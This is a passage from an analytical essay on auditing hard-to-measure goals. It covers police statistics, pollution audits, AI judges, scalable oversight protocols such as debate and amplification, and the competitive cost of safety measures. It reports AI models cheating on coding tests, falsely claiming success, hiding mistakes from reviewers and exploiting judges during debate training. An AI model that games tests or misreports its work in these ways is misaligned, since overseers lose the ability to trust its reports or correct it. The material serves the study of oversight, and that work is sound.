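The survey showed that the two trends were separating, but not which reports had gone missing or why. The inspectors could find out by following individual reports, but they might never have looked so closely without the survey and the whistleblower. Washington, which had no independent unit reviewing its crime figures, could not settle the same kind of dispute.

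The inspectorate re-inspected the forces over the following years, and its estimate of the share of crimes recorded rose from 80.5% in 2014 to 92.4% by the early 2020s. Recorded violence more than doubled within five years, while the survey showed no comparable rise. Part of the increase came from adding offences such as malicious messages to the category, and much of the rest came from better recording. A police chief who recorded violence honestly would therefore have looked much worse on this measure than one who kept hiding it. In 2024 the police figures still had not regained their official status.

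Qualitative auditing succeeded here, though slowly, because victims knew what had happened to them and could tell someone other than the police. A survey or file review would not expose a harm that its victims did not notice, such as an AI adviser gradually shaping their opinions.

### Ritual, disagreement and capture

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often become rituals. Auditors find it easier to inspect an organization's system of controls than the work those controls are supposed to protect. The organization learns to produce policies, logs and signatures for the auditors, and a clean report reassures everyone. When a scandal follows anyway, people usually demand more audits.

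Power's criticism applies most strongly to audits of paperwork. A policy saying that officers must record crimes properly won't satisfy an inspector who listens to a victim's original call. But staff can also learn to write case notes for the inspector. A caseworker who expects an audit might spend an extra ten minutes making each decision look well considered, leaving less time for the next claimant. Power's argument is based on his interpretation of how audit spread through British institutions, so it does not establish how often staff do this.

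Auditors also disagree with each other. In 2014 a leading machine-learning conference, now called NeurIPS, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers, and one committee rejected more than half of what the other accepted. METR's maintainers were inconsistent enough that METR had to adjust for it by having them judge human-written patches too.

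Disagreement between auditors is a serious problem if an auditor's verdict alone decides who loses a job or a licence. It matters less when the auditor reports something others can check. It took judgement to notice the patients waiting in ambulances, but once someone has pointed them out, anyone can count them. An audit can therefore be useful even if two auditors would have noticed different things.

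Capture, in which auditors come to serve the people they audit, is harder to detect but partly fixable. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors found only 7% of plants over the limit for soot and dust, while independent measurements put 59% over it. In a two-year experiment, the state assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. These auditors became 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as within the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. However, most qualitative judgements can't be checked against a true value, as pollution readings can.

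AI companies still make many of the most important judgements about their own models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on each new model's risks but decides by "vibes" whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of these decisions are good, but he rejects the company's judgement about how much its models speed up its own research, because METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times for a slightly different internal model. Such cases require judgement, and critics would have less reason to distrust it if it came from outside the company.

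Outside auditors need access to the company. Zvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the company. They should see much more than a visitor would, but a company that can withdraw their access still has leverage over them.

Institutions also tend to turn audits into scores. School inspectors in England used to spend days in a school and then give it one of four overall grades, such as "Good", which parents and officials could easily compare. Ruth Perry, a headteacher, killed herself in 2023 after inspectors gave her school the lowest grade, and a coroner found that the inspection had contributed to her death. The government ended the single overall grade for state schools in 2024, but the report cards that replaced it still grade several areas. Grades make it easier for the public to act on an audit,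 but they also give schools something to prepare for and draw attention away from the inspectors' fuller account.

### When an AI system does the reading

An AI system can read far more cases than a human team. In 2025 Anthropic tested AI auditors on a model that it had trained to have a hidden flaw. A single auditor found the cause in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many auditors raised this to 42%. That October the company released Petri, a tool in which one model holds long conversations with another and a third model grades them. In early trials, some models tried to report a company for obviously harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets, and a checklist of dangerous behaviour could easily have missed this.

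AI systems can also conduct interviews, which might let institutions hear from many more of the people they affect. In December 2025 Anthropic published the results of Claude's interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, and in 2026 it published a round with about 81,000 Claude users. In the first round, 65% described AI mainly as helping them with their work, while such use made up 47% in records of actual conversations with Claude. The two figures come from different samples and aren't strictly comparable, but interviews rely on what people say about themselves. A company's model is also not an independent interviewer when it asks about the company's product.

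AI judges do worst where the work is hard to inspect. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects well enough for a client to accept the work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would. The developers adjusted its standard until it matched human judges on four older models, then tried it on two new ones:

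| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track relative progress, but it badly overstated how much of the work was good enough. On one architectural project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in professional software, which AI systems still do poorly, so an AI judge tends to fail at the same things as the AI worker.

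Judges can be unreliable on simpler material too. *Veritas* (2026) gave the AI judge for a 500-task benchmark identical input twice, with its deliberate randomness turned off, and the judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks. Rajan asked an AI judge whether new tests would block known cheats. He could check 42 of its positive verdicts by running the code, and 16 of them were wrong, even though he had already discarded tests that failed on the official fix.

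Repeating the judgement helps with random errors like those in *Veritas*, but it doesn't help with errors that every judge shares, and neither do panels of graders. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra is especially good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but training against AI graders would be expected to encourage that skill.

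AI auditors can be trusted more to search for problems than to make the final judgment. A model could read every conversation from a new chatbot and pass on the hundred strangest for a person to read in full. This saves a lot of time, but the person would miss any problem that the model classifies as normal. Reading another fifty conversations chosen at random would offer some protection and take far less time than reading everything.

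### Hours, delays and rare faults

Expert reading is slow. Rajan reports that the maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours reviewing 731 tasks, or about 33 minutes per task, and repaired or removed 480 of them. When he later had an AI system try once to cheat on each of 100 repaired tasks, it succeeded on 23. By comparison, the model calls for his own checks on SWE-bench Verified cost $14.36, though those checks could only find differences that appeared when the code ran.

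Rare faults take much longer to find. An auditor has to read about 3,000 random cases to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one case in a thousand. At half an hour each, that would take 1,500 hours, or most of a working year. Audits are better suited to common faults, or to places where a complaint or a strange statistic already suggests a problem.

Delay is the more obvious drawback for a company racing its competitors. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A week-long audit before each would have delayed every release by a week, while a rival that trusted its A/B tests could release immediately. The audits would have spared OpenAI an embarrassing reversal in April 2025, but they would have held up the updates that were fine for just as long.

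The cost is also likely to rise as AI systems take on larger jobs. The Remote Labor Index gives a model up to 24 hours and usually $50 of computation for a project, and human judges then have to compare the result with a professional's work. The Center for AI Safety says that scoring becomes more expensive as models improve, which makes an automated judge more tempting. If producing a building plan keeps getting cheaper while checking one still takes an architect an afternoon, checking will eventually make up most of the cost.

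## Scalable oversight of goals that are hard to measure

Scalable oversight refers to methods that use AI to help people supervise work they could not judge unaided. When checking work takes longer than doing it, people can have AI help with the checking and still make the final judgement themselves. The hope is that human judgement will improve as AI does, so that supervisors never fall too far behind.

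In Christiano's example, a developer can easily reward an AI system for winning Bob's vote, but not for helping him work out what is true, because nobody can reliably tell whether it has. If a judge had enough help to distinguish good advice from advice that only sounds good, the judge's verdict could serve as the reward. Some other defences, such as MONA, also need a judge like this.

Most work in this field builds on three proposals from 2018: amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate. We can compare them using the example of a city deciding whether to move £5 million a year from police patrols to youth clubs. Reported crime could rise or fall next year for many reasons besides the move. The effect on teenagers' lives will take a decade to appear, and nobody will see how the same teenagers would have turned out without the clubs.

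### A youth-club budget under three protocols

Amplification, which Christiano proposed with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, starts with a person, here a policy analyst, and a weak AI assistant. The analyst splits the question into smaller ones, such as what patrols prevent now and what happened in cities that opened youth clubs. Copies of the assistant answer these, and the analyst combines their answers into a recommendation. The developer then trains the assistant to produce by itself what the analyst and the copies produced together. The analyst can now give copies of the improved assistant harder subquestions, and the cycle repeats.

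Suppose the analyst always asks five subquestions, and the first assistant can do only what the analyst could do alone in ten minutes. After four rounds, the assistant imitates a tree of 781 analysts, with one at the top and 5, 25, 125 and 625 on the levels below. At ten minutes each, that is about 130 hours of human thought, though the real analyst never spent more than ten minutes on a question.

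Mistakes can accumulate in such a tree. If each piece is right 99% of the time and one mistake spoils the recommendation, the recommendation will be right less than once in a thousand times. Real mistakes are often harmless, and the analyst may catch some of the others, but the method still needs a way to contain them. The 2018 experiments used small algorithmic problems, with a program in place of the person. Tests that split a judgement among real people have been less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

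Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which trains AI systems with rewards instead of the imitation used in amplification. People rate a system's work, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the system is trained to get high predicted ratings. Few councillors could rate a full memo on the youth-club budget unaided, so the developer first trains AI helpers on narrower jobs that people can rate. One helper checks the sums, another summarizes past studies, and a third lists the residents who would lose out. A person then uses these helpers to rate whole memos, and the developer trains the adviser on those ratings. The adviser could later help people rate something harder, such as a ten-year plan for the city.

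An adviser trained this way can find ideas that no analyst would have, but it can also exploit whatever the raters and their helpers overlook. If the helper that summarizes studies never mentions who paid for them, the adviser isn't penalized for relying on research funded by a security firm. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how autonomous AI systems fail, notes that the method relies on learned evaluators for part of the judgement, whereas in debate a person chooses between competing explanations.

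Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. The copy in favour of the clubs might cite a city where crime fell after clubs opened. Its opponent might reply that crime fell just as much in neighbouring cities that opened none. The judge can then check the neighbouring cities' figures without assessing all the evidence on youth work. Of the 781 pieces in the tree, a debate covers only the five along a single branch. Prover-verifier games also train a model against a checker, but mainly to make the model's reasoning readable.

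Supporters of debate assume that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This assumption can fail if a debater makes an obfuscated argument, a long chain of plausible steps with a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but cannot show the judge where the flaw is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) mentions a 2025 variant, prover-estimator debate, designed to reduce this risk.

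### Mistakes that reviewers miss

All three proposals are for work that people find hard to judge, but some such work is much harder to judge than the rest. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a May paper from the UK AI Security Institute, separate crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which do not. People can judge some fuzzy tasks well even if they cannot explain how, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. On a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, human judgement is systematically flawed. The city's decision includes all of these:

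| Kind of task | Example |
|---|---|
| Crisp | Adding up what the youth clubs would cost |
| Fuzzy but easy to supervise | Telling whether a leaflet about the clubs is clear |
| Hard-to-supervise fuzzy | Deciding whether results from other cities would hold here |

Experts can share a flawed judgement for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

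Bowkis and colleagues argue that training an AI system on human approval leaves it making mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose 40 of every 100 policy memos contain a serious mistake, and reviewers catch 30 of those 40. If training removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch, 10 memos in 100 are still bad. That is a large improvement, but reviewers, who used to catch three-quarters of the bad memos, now catch none. Training might also teach the system to hide some mistakes instead of avoiding them. If it hides 10 of the 30 that reviewers used to catch, 20 memos in 100 are bad and reviewers still see no problem.

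Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an AI doing research might name a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) "scheming_test.py", which could reveal its purpose to the model being tested. AI can also produce more research than reviewers have time to read, and may one day rely on arguments they cannot follow. Current models already make many errors on difficult work. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so the worry is mostly about future systems.

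Measuring what a checker misses requires knowing the right answers and hiding them from the checker. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) did this with school mathematics. It studied a common way to save money, in which a cheap model answers most questions, a second model checks the answers, and a powerful model replaces those the checker rejects. With the checker held fixed, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 12% to 55% as the answering model grew from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, then levelled off. Larger models made subtler mistakes. Nobody had trained them to fool the checker, so the rise shows the effect of greater ability. Training models on approval could increase the share further.

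On harder problems, a stronger checker cut the share of wrong answers that got accepted from 42% to about 5%. But it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it turned away roughly one correct answer in seven, and the powerful model had to handle nearly half the questions.

Rajput and colleagues trained the cheap model on corrected versions of its rejected answers, hoping to improve it, but it got worse. In one run, the true error rate of the answers that users would receive ranged from 14% to 32%, while the checker's estimate stayed near 3%. The experiment shows that a company can't learn how many errors its checker misses from the checker's own estimates. It doesn't confirm that training shifts a model's errors toward ones the checker misses, because the training never improved the model.

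### Ten papers and one hidden assumption

Splitting a task is supposed to give people pieces they can judge. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough, partly because some pieces will still require difficult judgement. For example, experts may disagree about a smaller question such as how well a Glasgow youth club's results apply to another city. Most protocols rely on one person being able to answer each piece clearly and correctly. Splitting is still useful if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research.

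Splitting a claim into smaller pieces gives a true claim more chances to fail a check and leaves the reviewer with less energy for each one. In Zhang and colleagues' model, splitting helps only when the checks become simpler by enough to make up for there being more of them.

Bowkis and colleagues' other doubt is about combining the separate pieces of work. They imagine that an AI system has written ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. Suppose researchers start by giving scheming a 50% chance, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1, so the chance of scheming is about 0.1%.

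Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave. After seeing the results, the researchers think there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers reveal nothing and the chance of scheming is still 50%:

P(scheming) = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%

The risk is about 50 times what it seemed. Ten more papers based on the same theory would lower it only to 5.0%, whereas one good test of the theory could change it a lot. This can happen even if none of the papers contains a mistake. If the researchers don't know that the papers share an assumption, they have no reason to do this calculation.

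Debate was designed for deductive arguments, in which one bad step is enough to invalidate the conclusion. Here every step could be sound and the combined conclusion still badly overconfident. An opposing debater could point out the shared theory, but two copies of one model may both assume it. Asking an AI system to select the few most important papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training AI to condense a body of research into a few new studies, and scoring these on how well another system can use them to predict the original conclusions. They propose this as a research project and have not tested it.

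Their argument is about alignment research, where they think mistakes have to be caught in advance because deploying a misaligned AI system could be catastrophic. Most policies are easier to reverse. A city can try youth clubs in two districts and close them if they don't work, and a higher court can overturn a bad ruling. Their argument therefore applies mainly to decisions that are hard to reverse, such as giving an AI system control of a service that the city can no longer run without it.

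The doubts about judgement and correlated evidence apply almost unchanged to policy and law. Ten studies of youth clubs may all measure success by police records, and a long line of court rulings may rest on one weak precedent. Trial and error also corrects such mistakes less well than it might seem, because a two-year pilot will produce reliable figures on attendance and reported crime but little evidence on whether teenagers went on to live better lives. If the city judged the pilot by those figures alone, it would be relying on the proxies again.

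### What judges have gained from debate

Researchers have tested debate more than the other two proposals. They almost always use questions with known answers, because otherwise they could not tell whether judges had become more accurate. The original 2018 experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, received only six pixels of each picture. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters competing to influence its answer chose the pixels.

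In a more realistic test in 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about short stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without help. AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tried a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, in which judges could usually see everything the debaters saw. Judges usually did better with debate than with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer it may have been told to defend, but they did not consistently do better than when they answered alone. Elasky and colleagues point out that the gains also shrink when judges can read the story. Some of the benefit in the earlier studies therefore probably came from debaters quoting useful passages rather than from judges reasoning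 better.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave debaters no hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Across five experiments, the study had 507 human judges, about half of whom started with a false belief about the general topic.

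| What human judges received | Right beforehand | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, with several judges casting weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the first and last rows are statistically significant, but the gain on related subtopics could easily be chance. The debate group also started out less accurate than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Debate helped people correct mistaken beliefs, but a single judge who is right 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, would still be a poor source of training rewards.

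Carro and colleagues found less benefit for AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Letting AI judges deliberate or vote in groups brought no significant improvement. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

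Elasky and colleagues got better results from AI judges by changing the format. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic decides whether it agrees with the solution, so neither has to defend something it thinks is false. The judge then says whether the solution is correct. They tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a program could check. The score below averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. In the baseline, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

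| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three cases with large gains, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic had almost no such advantage, and the judge did much less of its own checking when it had a critic. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. This matters in training because approving a wrong solution trains a model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only loses a good example. Because they tested only five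 pairings, Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis.

They also found that the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit, at least when the models had not been trained to debate. This fits earlier evidence that AI-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invent flaws. Larger models are better critics, but their own work is also harder to criticize.

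*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI advisers who disagree should work together, rather than compete, to reduce their dispute to a simpler point that the judge can verify. In the youth-club debate, that point might be whether crime also fell in neighbouring cities. The paper argues that weak judges need this kind of help because adversarial persuasion demands too much of them. However, if the advisers make the same mistake, they will not bring it to the judge.

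How well any oversight protocol works depends on how much more capable the system is than its overseer. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues measured this in four games, using the Elo ratings known from chess. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger chess player would score about 91%, the overseer succeeded in 51.7% of debates. It succeeded only 13.5% of the time in Mafia, a game of hidden identities, and even less often at finding deliberate flaws in code or winning a war game. These rates fell further as the overseen system became stronger. Some plans keep the gap small by having each generation of AI oversee a slightly better one, but the risk of failure grows with each step. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, all the steps in a chain of ten succeed about 60% of the time.

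Most of these studies used debate to help a judge but did not train models to win. Training is a harder test, because rewarding a model for convincing a judge also rewards it for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite two training studies from 2026. In one, debating before a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but they also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Developers would have trouble telling which of these had happened if nobody could measure the goal.

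### Whether better reasoning will come by default

Shah, commenting on *What failure looks like*, expected society to avoid this kind of drift by default. Christiano's story seems to assume that human reasoning will stay about as powerful as it is now, but people could use increasingly capable AI to improve it. In the same discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman made a related argument that a long period of slow drift is unlikely. If people have fairly well-aligned AI, he expects them to use it at once to build better-aligned AI and to undo much of the existing damage, such as the manipulation caused by maximizing clicks. If they have lost the ability to undo that damage, he expects them to lose nearly all control.

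Christiano answered a similar comment from Tobias Baumann, though he did not reply directly to Shah's. Baumann had argued that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals. Christiano agreed that AI will not necessarily be best at pursuing easily measured goals. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with machine learning, which largely means trying many things and doing more of what works. He wrote that getting past this in some sense requires solving alignment, and his median expectation was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

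On this view, people have to work out how to train AI to improve human reasoning, and cannot count on more capable AI doing so by default. A company could sell an assistant as an aid to clear thinking and train it on whether users say it helped. That would reward making users feel less uncertain, whether or not they had learned anything. Another commenter, SoerenMind, pointed out that moderately aligned AI might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. People could use its solutions safely if they could check them, but then supervision would have been fairly easy to begin with.

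Shah's optimism is most convincing where people can test the help they get. An assistant that finds an error in a budget has improved the analyst's reasoning, and she can confirm the error in a minute. For questions that are harder to test, such as the long-term value of youth clubs, Carro and colleagues' experiment offers some support, since debate corrected judges' false beliefs. But the debaters argued because researchers had told them to, and nobody had trained them to persuade those judges.

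### Training on easier tasks

Developers could also avoid judging the hardest tasks by training an AI system on similar tasks that people can supervise, then relying on it to generalize to the harder ones. For example, an AI adviser could practise by predicting the results of completed policy trials, then advise the city on youth clubs.

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this called weak-to-strong generalization. They trained a strong model on a weaker model's imperfect labels, then measured how much of the gap between the two the strong model had recovered:

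share recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose a weak model scores 60% and a strong model trained on correct labels would score 90%. If the strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half the gap. With the best training method, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks despite learning from a GPT-2-level model. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, where simple training usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Of these tasks, predicting preferences is the most like judging policy advice. Calculating the share of the gap recovered also requires correct labels, so nobody can do it for the tasks that matter most here.

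In an alignment example from Bowkis and colleagues, developers want a system that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest, so they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The tasks look alike, and learning to predict the results could teach the system a lot about what drives a model's behaviour. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the system may learn only what scores well on them. Similarly, an adviser trained on old policy trials could become excellent at predicting what trials measure, such as attendance and reported crime.

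Bowkis and colleagues question whether AI's skill at writing shows, as some people think, that training on checkable tasks carries over to fuzzy ones. They argue that people can judge writing fairly well, so developers could train on it directly. To trust generalization on harder tasks, developers would need either a theory that predicts when it works or a way to check the results, which scalable oversight could provide. For example, a city could use debates to examine a sample of an AI adviser's recommendations. Keeping the verdicts out of the adviser's training would give it less opportunity to learn the judges' weaknesses.

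### What oversight costs and where it could pay

The amount of extra computation depends on when a developer uses a protocol. If writing an answer, a critique and a verdict each takes the same amount of computation, checking every answer triples the total, an alignment tax of 200%. A developer who uses the protocol only in training does the extra computation once, and the finished system needs no more computation to run. Dropping rebuttals, as Elasky and colleagues' results suggest, would save some of the extra computation.

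The time spent on human judging is harder to reduce. Reading one of Carro and colleagues' debates of up to 600 words takes about three minutes, so judging 100,000 of them would take about 5,000 hours. A serious policy question would need a much longer debate and a more careful judge. Collecting human verdicts also slows training, and if the model keeps changing in the meantime, the verdicts become less relevant to its current work. AI judges are faster, but the experiments give mixed evidence on whether debate makes them more accurate. Training a reward model to predict the human verdicts would also save time, but it would give the system another proxy to exploit.

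Scalable oversight could nevertheless give developers who adopt it an advantage over their rivals. Elasky and colleagues note that AI has advanced more slowly in fields where programs cannot easily check the results, such as creative writing and the design of scientific experiments. A developer that can reliably judge policy advice could train a system to give better advice, while a competitor that relied on outcomes would have almost nothing to train on.

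Nobody has shown that any protocol is reliable enough to oversee goals that are hard to measure. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* says it is too early even to rank the protocols for practical use. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing them on questions that only experts can judge, to see how close non-experts with AI help come to the experts' answers. A city could run such a test on old planning disputes before using a protocol for its youth-club budget, but it would still have to assume that the protocol works on questions that experts cannot judge either.

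## Whether costly defences survive competition

A defence against drift toward proxies can work well and still disappear because its users lose business to rivals who go without it. The argument for expecting this is that defences take resources, which rivals can save by not adopting them. Buyers, investors and governments reward performance they can measure, and much of what a defence protects isn't measured. On this argument, adopters fall behind until they drop the defence or lose their influence.

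Christiano applies the same reasoning to countries in *What failure looks like*. He expects some states to slow their adoption of AI and quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Their citizens would also struggle to see what they had gained, because AI systems elsewhere would be pursuing the appearance of prosperity, which is one of the easily measured goals.

### How a small handicap adds up

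Suppose two companies start with equal sales, and one adopts a defence that lowers its sales relative to its rival's by 5% every quarter. After *n* quarters, its sales are 0.95ⁿ times its rival's. After 20 quarters, that ratio is 0.36, so its share of their combined sales has fallen from 50% to about 26%.

The outcome depends heavily on whether the handicap repeats. Building an audit tool is a one-off tax, which sets a company back once. A proportional tax takes the same share every period, for instance when every answer needs 5% more computation. Human review is a growing tax if AI output keeps rising faster than the number of cases each reviewer can handle. The safer company's share of the two companies' sales might develop like this:

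| Handicap | After 4 quarters | After 20 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, once | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| 5% every quarter | 44.9% | 26.4% |
| 1% in the first quarter, 2% in the second, and so on up to 20% | 47.5% | 9.4% |

For the first two years, the growing handicap does less damage than the constant one. A company could adopt the defence because the handicap seemed manageable and only later find that it wasn't.

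A proportional tax doesn't always compound. If each answer costs 5% more to produce but no customers leave, the company makes less profit but keeps its half of the market. The tax compounds when this quarter's loss makes next quarter's worse, because customers leave for good or the company has less to spend on its next model. AI developers have reason to worry about both. Training a model costs about the same however many people use it, so a company with 26% of the market has to recover that cost from roughly a third as many customers as its rival.

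Many defences also cause delay. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that the system completes half the time. In November 2026 it estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a developer that releases each model a month late has a time horizon of

2^(−1/3.6) ≈ 0.82

times what it would otherwise have been, or about 18% shorter. Where a rival's model can handle a 20-hour task, the delayed developer's can handle one of about 16.5 hours. The gap stays at 18% if the delay happens only once. A further month's delay in each of the next two years would leave the developer three months behind, with a time horizon 44% shorter.

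Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. If its whole schedule slipped by that much, its time horizon at any given date would be about 23% shorter. A developer with a three-month lead could accept that delay and still be first, but one with a week's lead would fall behind. How much safety work a developer can do and stay competitive therefore depends partly on how close its rivals are.

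Whether a defence survives competition also depends on how long the competition lasts. Christiano says in the comments on his essay that the period in which people lose the ability to steer society could be quite short in calendar time. A 5% handicap has little time to compound in a year, but a month's delay matters more if all the important decisions are made in that year.

### Which premises hold

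Competition doesn't threaten a defence that improves the product or has no drawbacks, but most defences have some. Training a model to write checkable solutions reduced its accuracy, using MONA means giving up strategies that no overseer would have foreseen, and human review takes more staff as output grows. However, customers preferred InstructGPT to less carefully trained models, and dropping rubric criteria at random had almost no drawbacks.

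Rivals can usually decline a defence unless someone stops them, and even a company that wants to adopt one may not promise to keep it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi describes an exchange between the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin complained that Anthropic's latest safety policy drops its unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about risks. Amodei pointed to costly things Anthropic had done anyway, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological content very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi accepts that the cost of these was substantial.

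Both lists could be fair. Anthropic seems willing to accept costs it can roughly predict, but the cost of a promise to stop until the risks are under control has no upper limit. Its models are still among the best available, so a company can exercise at least some restraint and stay near the front.

OpenAI has also put safety ahead of some production work, but partly in response to an obvious failure. After one of its models was involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company paused 25% of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A break-in gives managers a reason to accept such a pause, but drift toward easily measured goals may never produce an incident that everyone recognizes.

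The premise about buyers holds much better for some products than for others. A company that buys coding software can find out within weeks whether it crashes, and switch suppliers if it does. Economists call a product a "credence good" if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. A repair that a mechanic says the car needed is one example, and advice on a thirty-year policy is an extreme one. Buyers are therefore least able to reward a defence when the goal is hard to measure, which is when they most need one.

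### What platforms learned about quality

Social media companies have tested something close to this argument for more than a decade. They can rank posts by predicted clicks, comments and viewing time, or by quality, as measured by surveys that ask people which posts they found worthwhile. By randomly assigning millions of people to each ranking, they can measure how much usage they lose by ranking for quality.

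In several experiments, the loss was temporary. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube executive, wrote in 2021 that when the company started recommending videos by viewing time instead of clicks, views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube kept the change because it thought viewers were getting more from the videos they opened. Later, after surveys showed that most viewers disliked sensational tabloid-style videos, YouTube recommended such videos less, and viewing time rose by about 0.5% over two and a half months.

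Facebook ran a similar test with notifications. In 2022 its data scientists reported that people who received only the most important ones visited less at first, but after about a year they visited more and were more satisfied. A two-week test would have led the company to reject the change.

People need time to learn whether a service deserves their attention, which would explain the delay. In 2015, Google researchers reported that users who saw many poor advertisements gradually stopped clicking on advertisements in general, so short experiments overstated the revenue from showing more of them. Google then halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages.

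A company still has to get through the early loss. If usage falls by 2% for six months and then settles 1% above its old level, the company needs another year to recover what it lost. That is easy for Google but hard for a start-up that has to raise money in month five. Investors may react even sooner. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour posts from friends and family, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. Facebook's shares fell by more than 4% the next day.

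That change also shows that a company can give up usage to pursue quality and still only replace one flawed proxy with another. Facebook counted comments and reshares as signs of meaningful interaction, and its own researchers later warned that this rewarded outrage.

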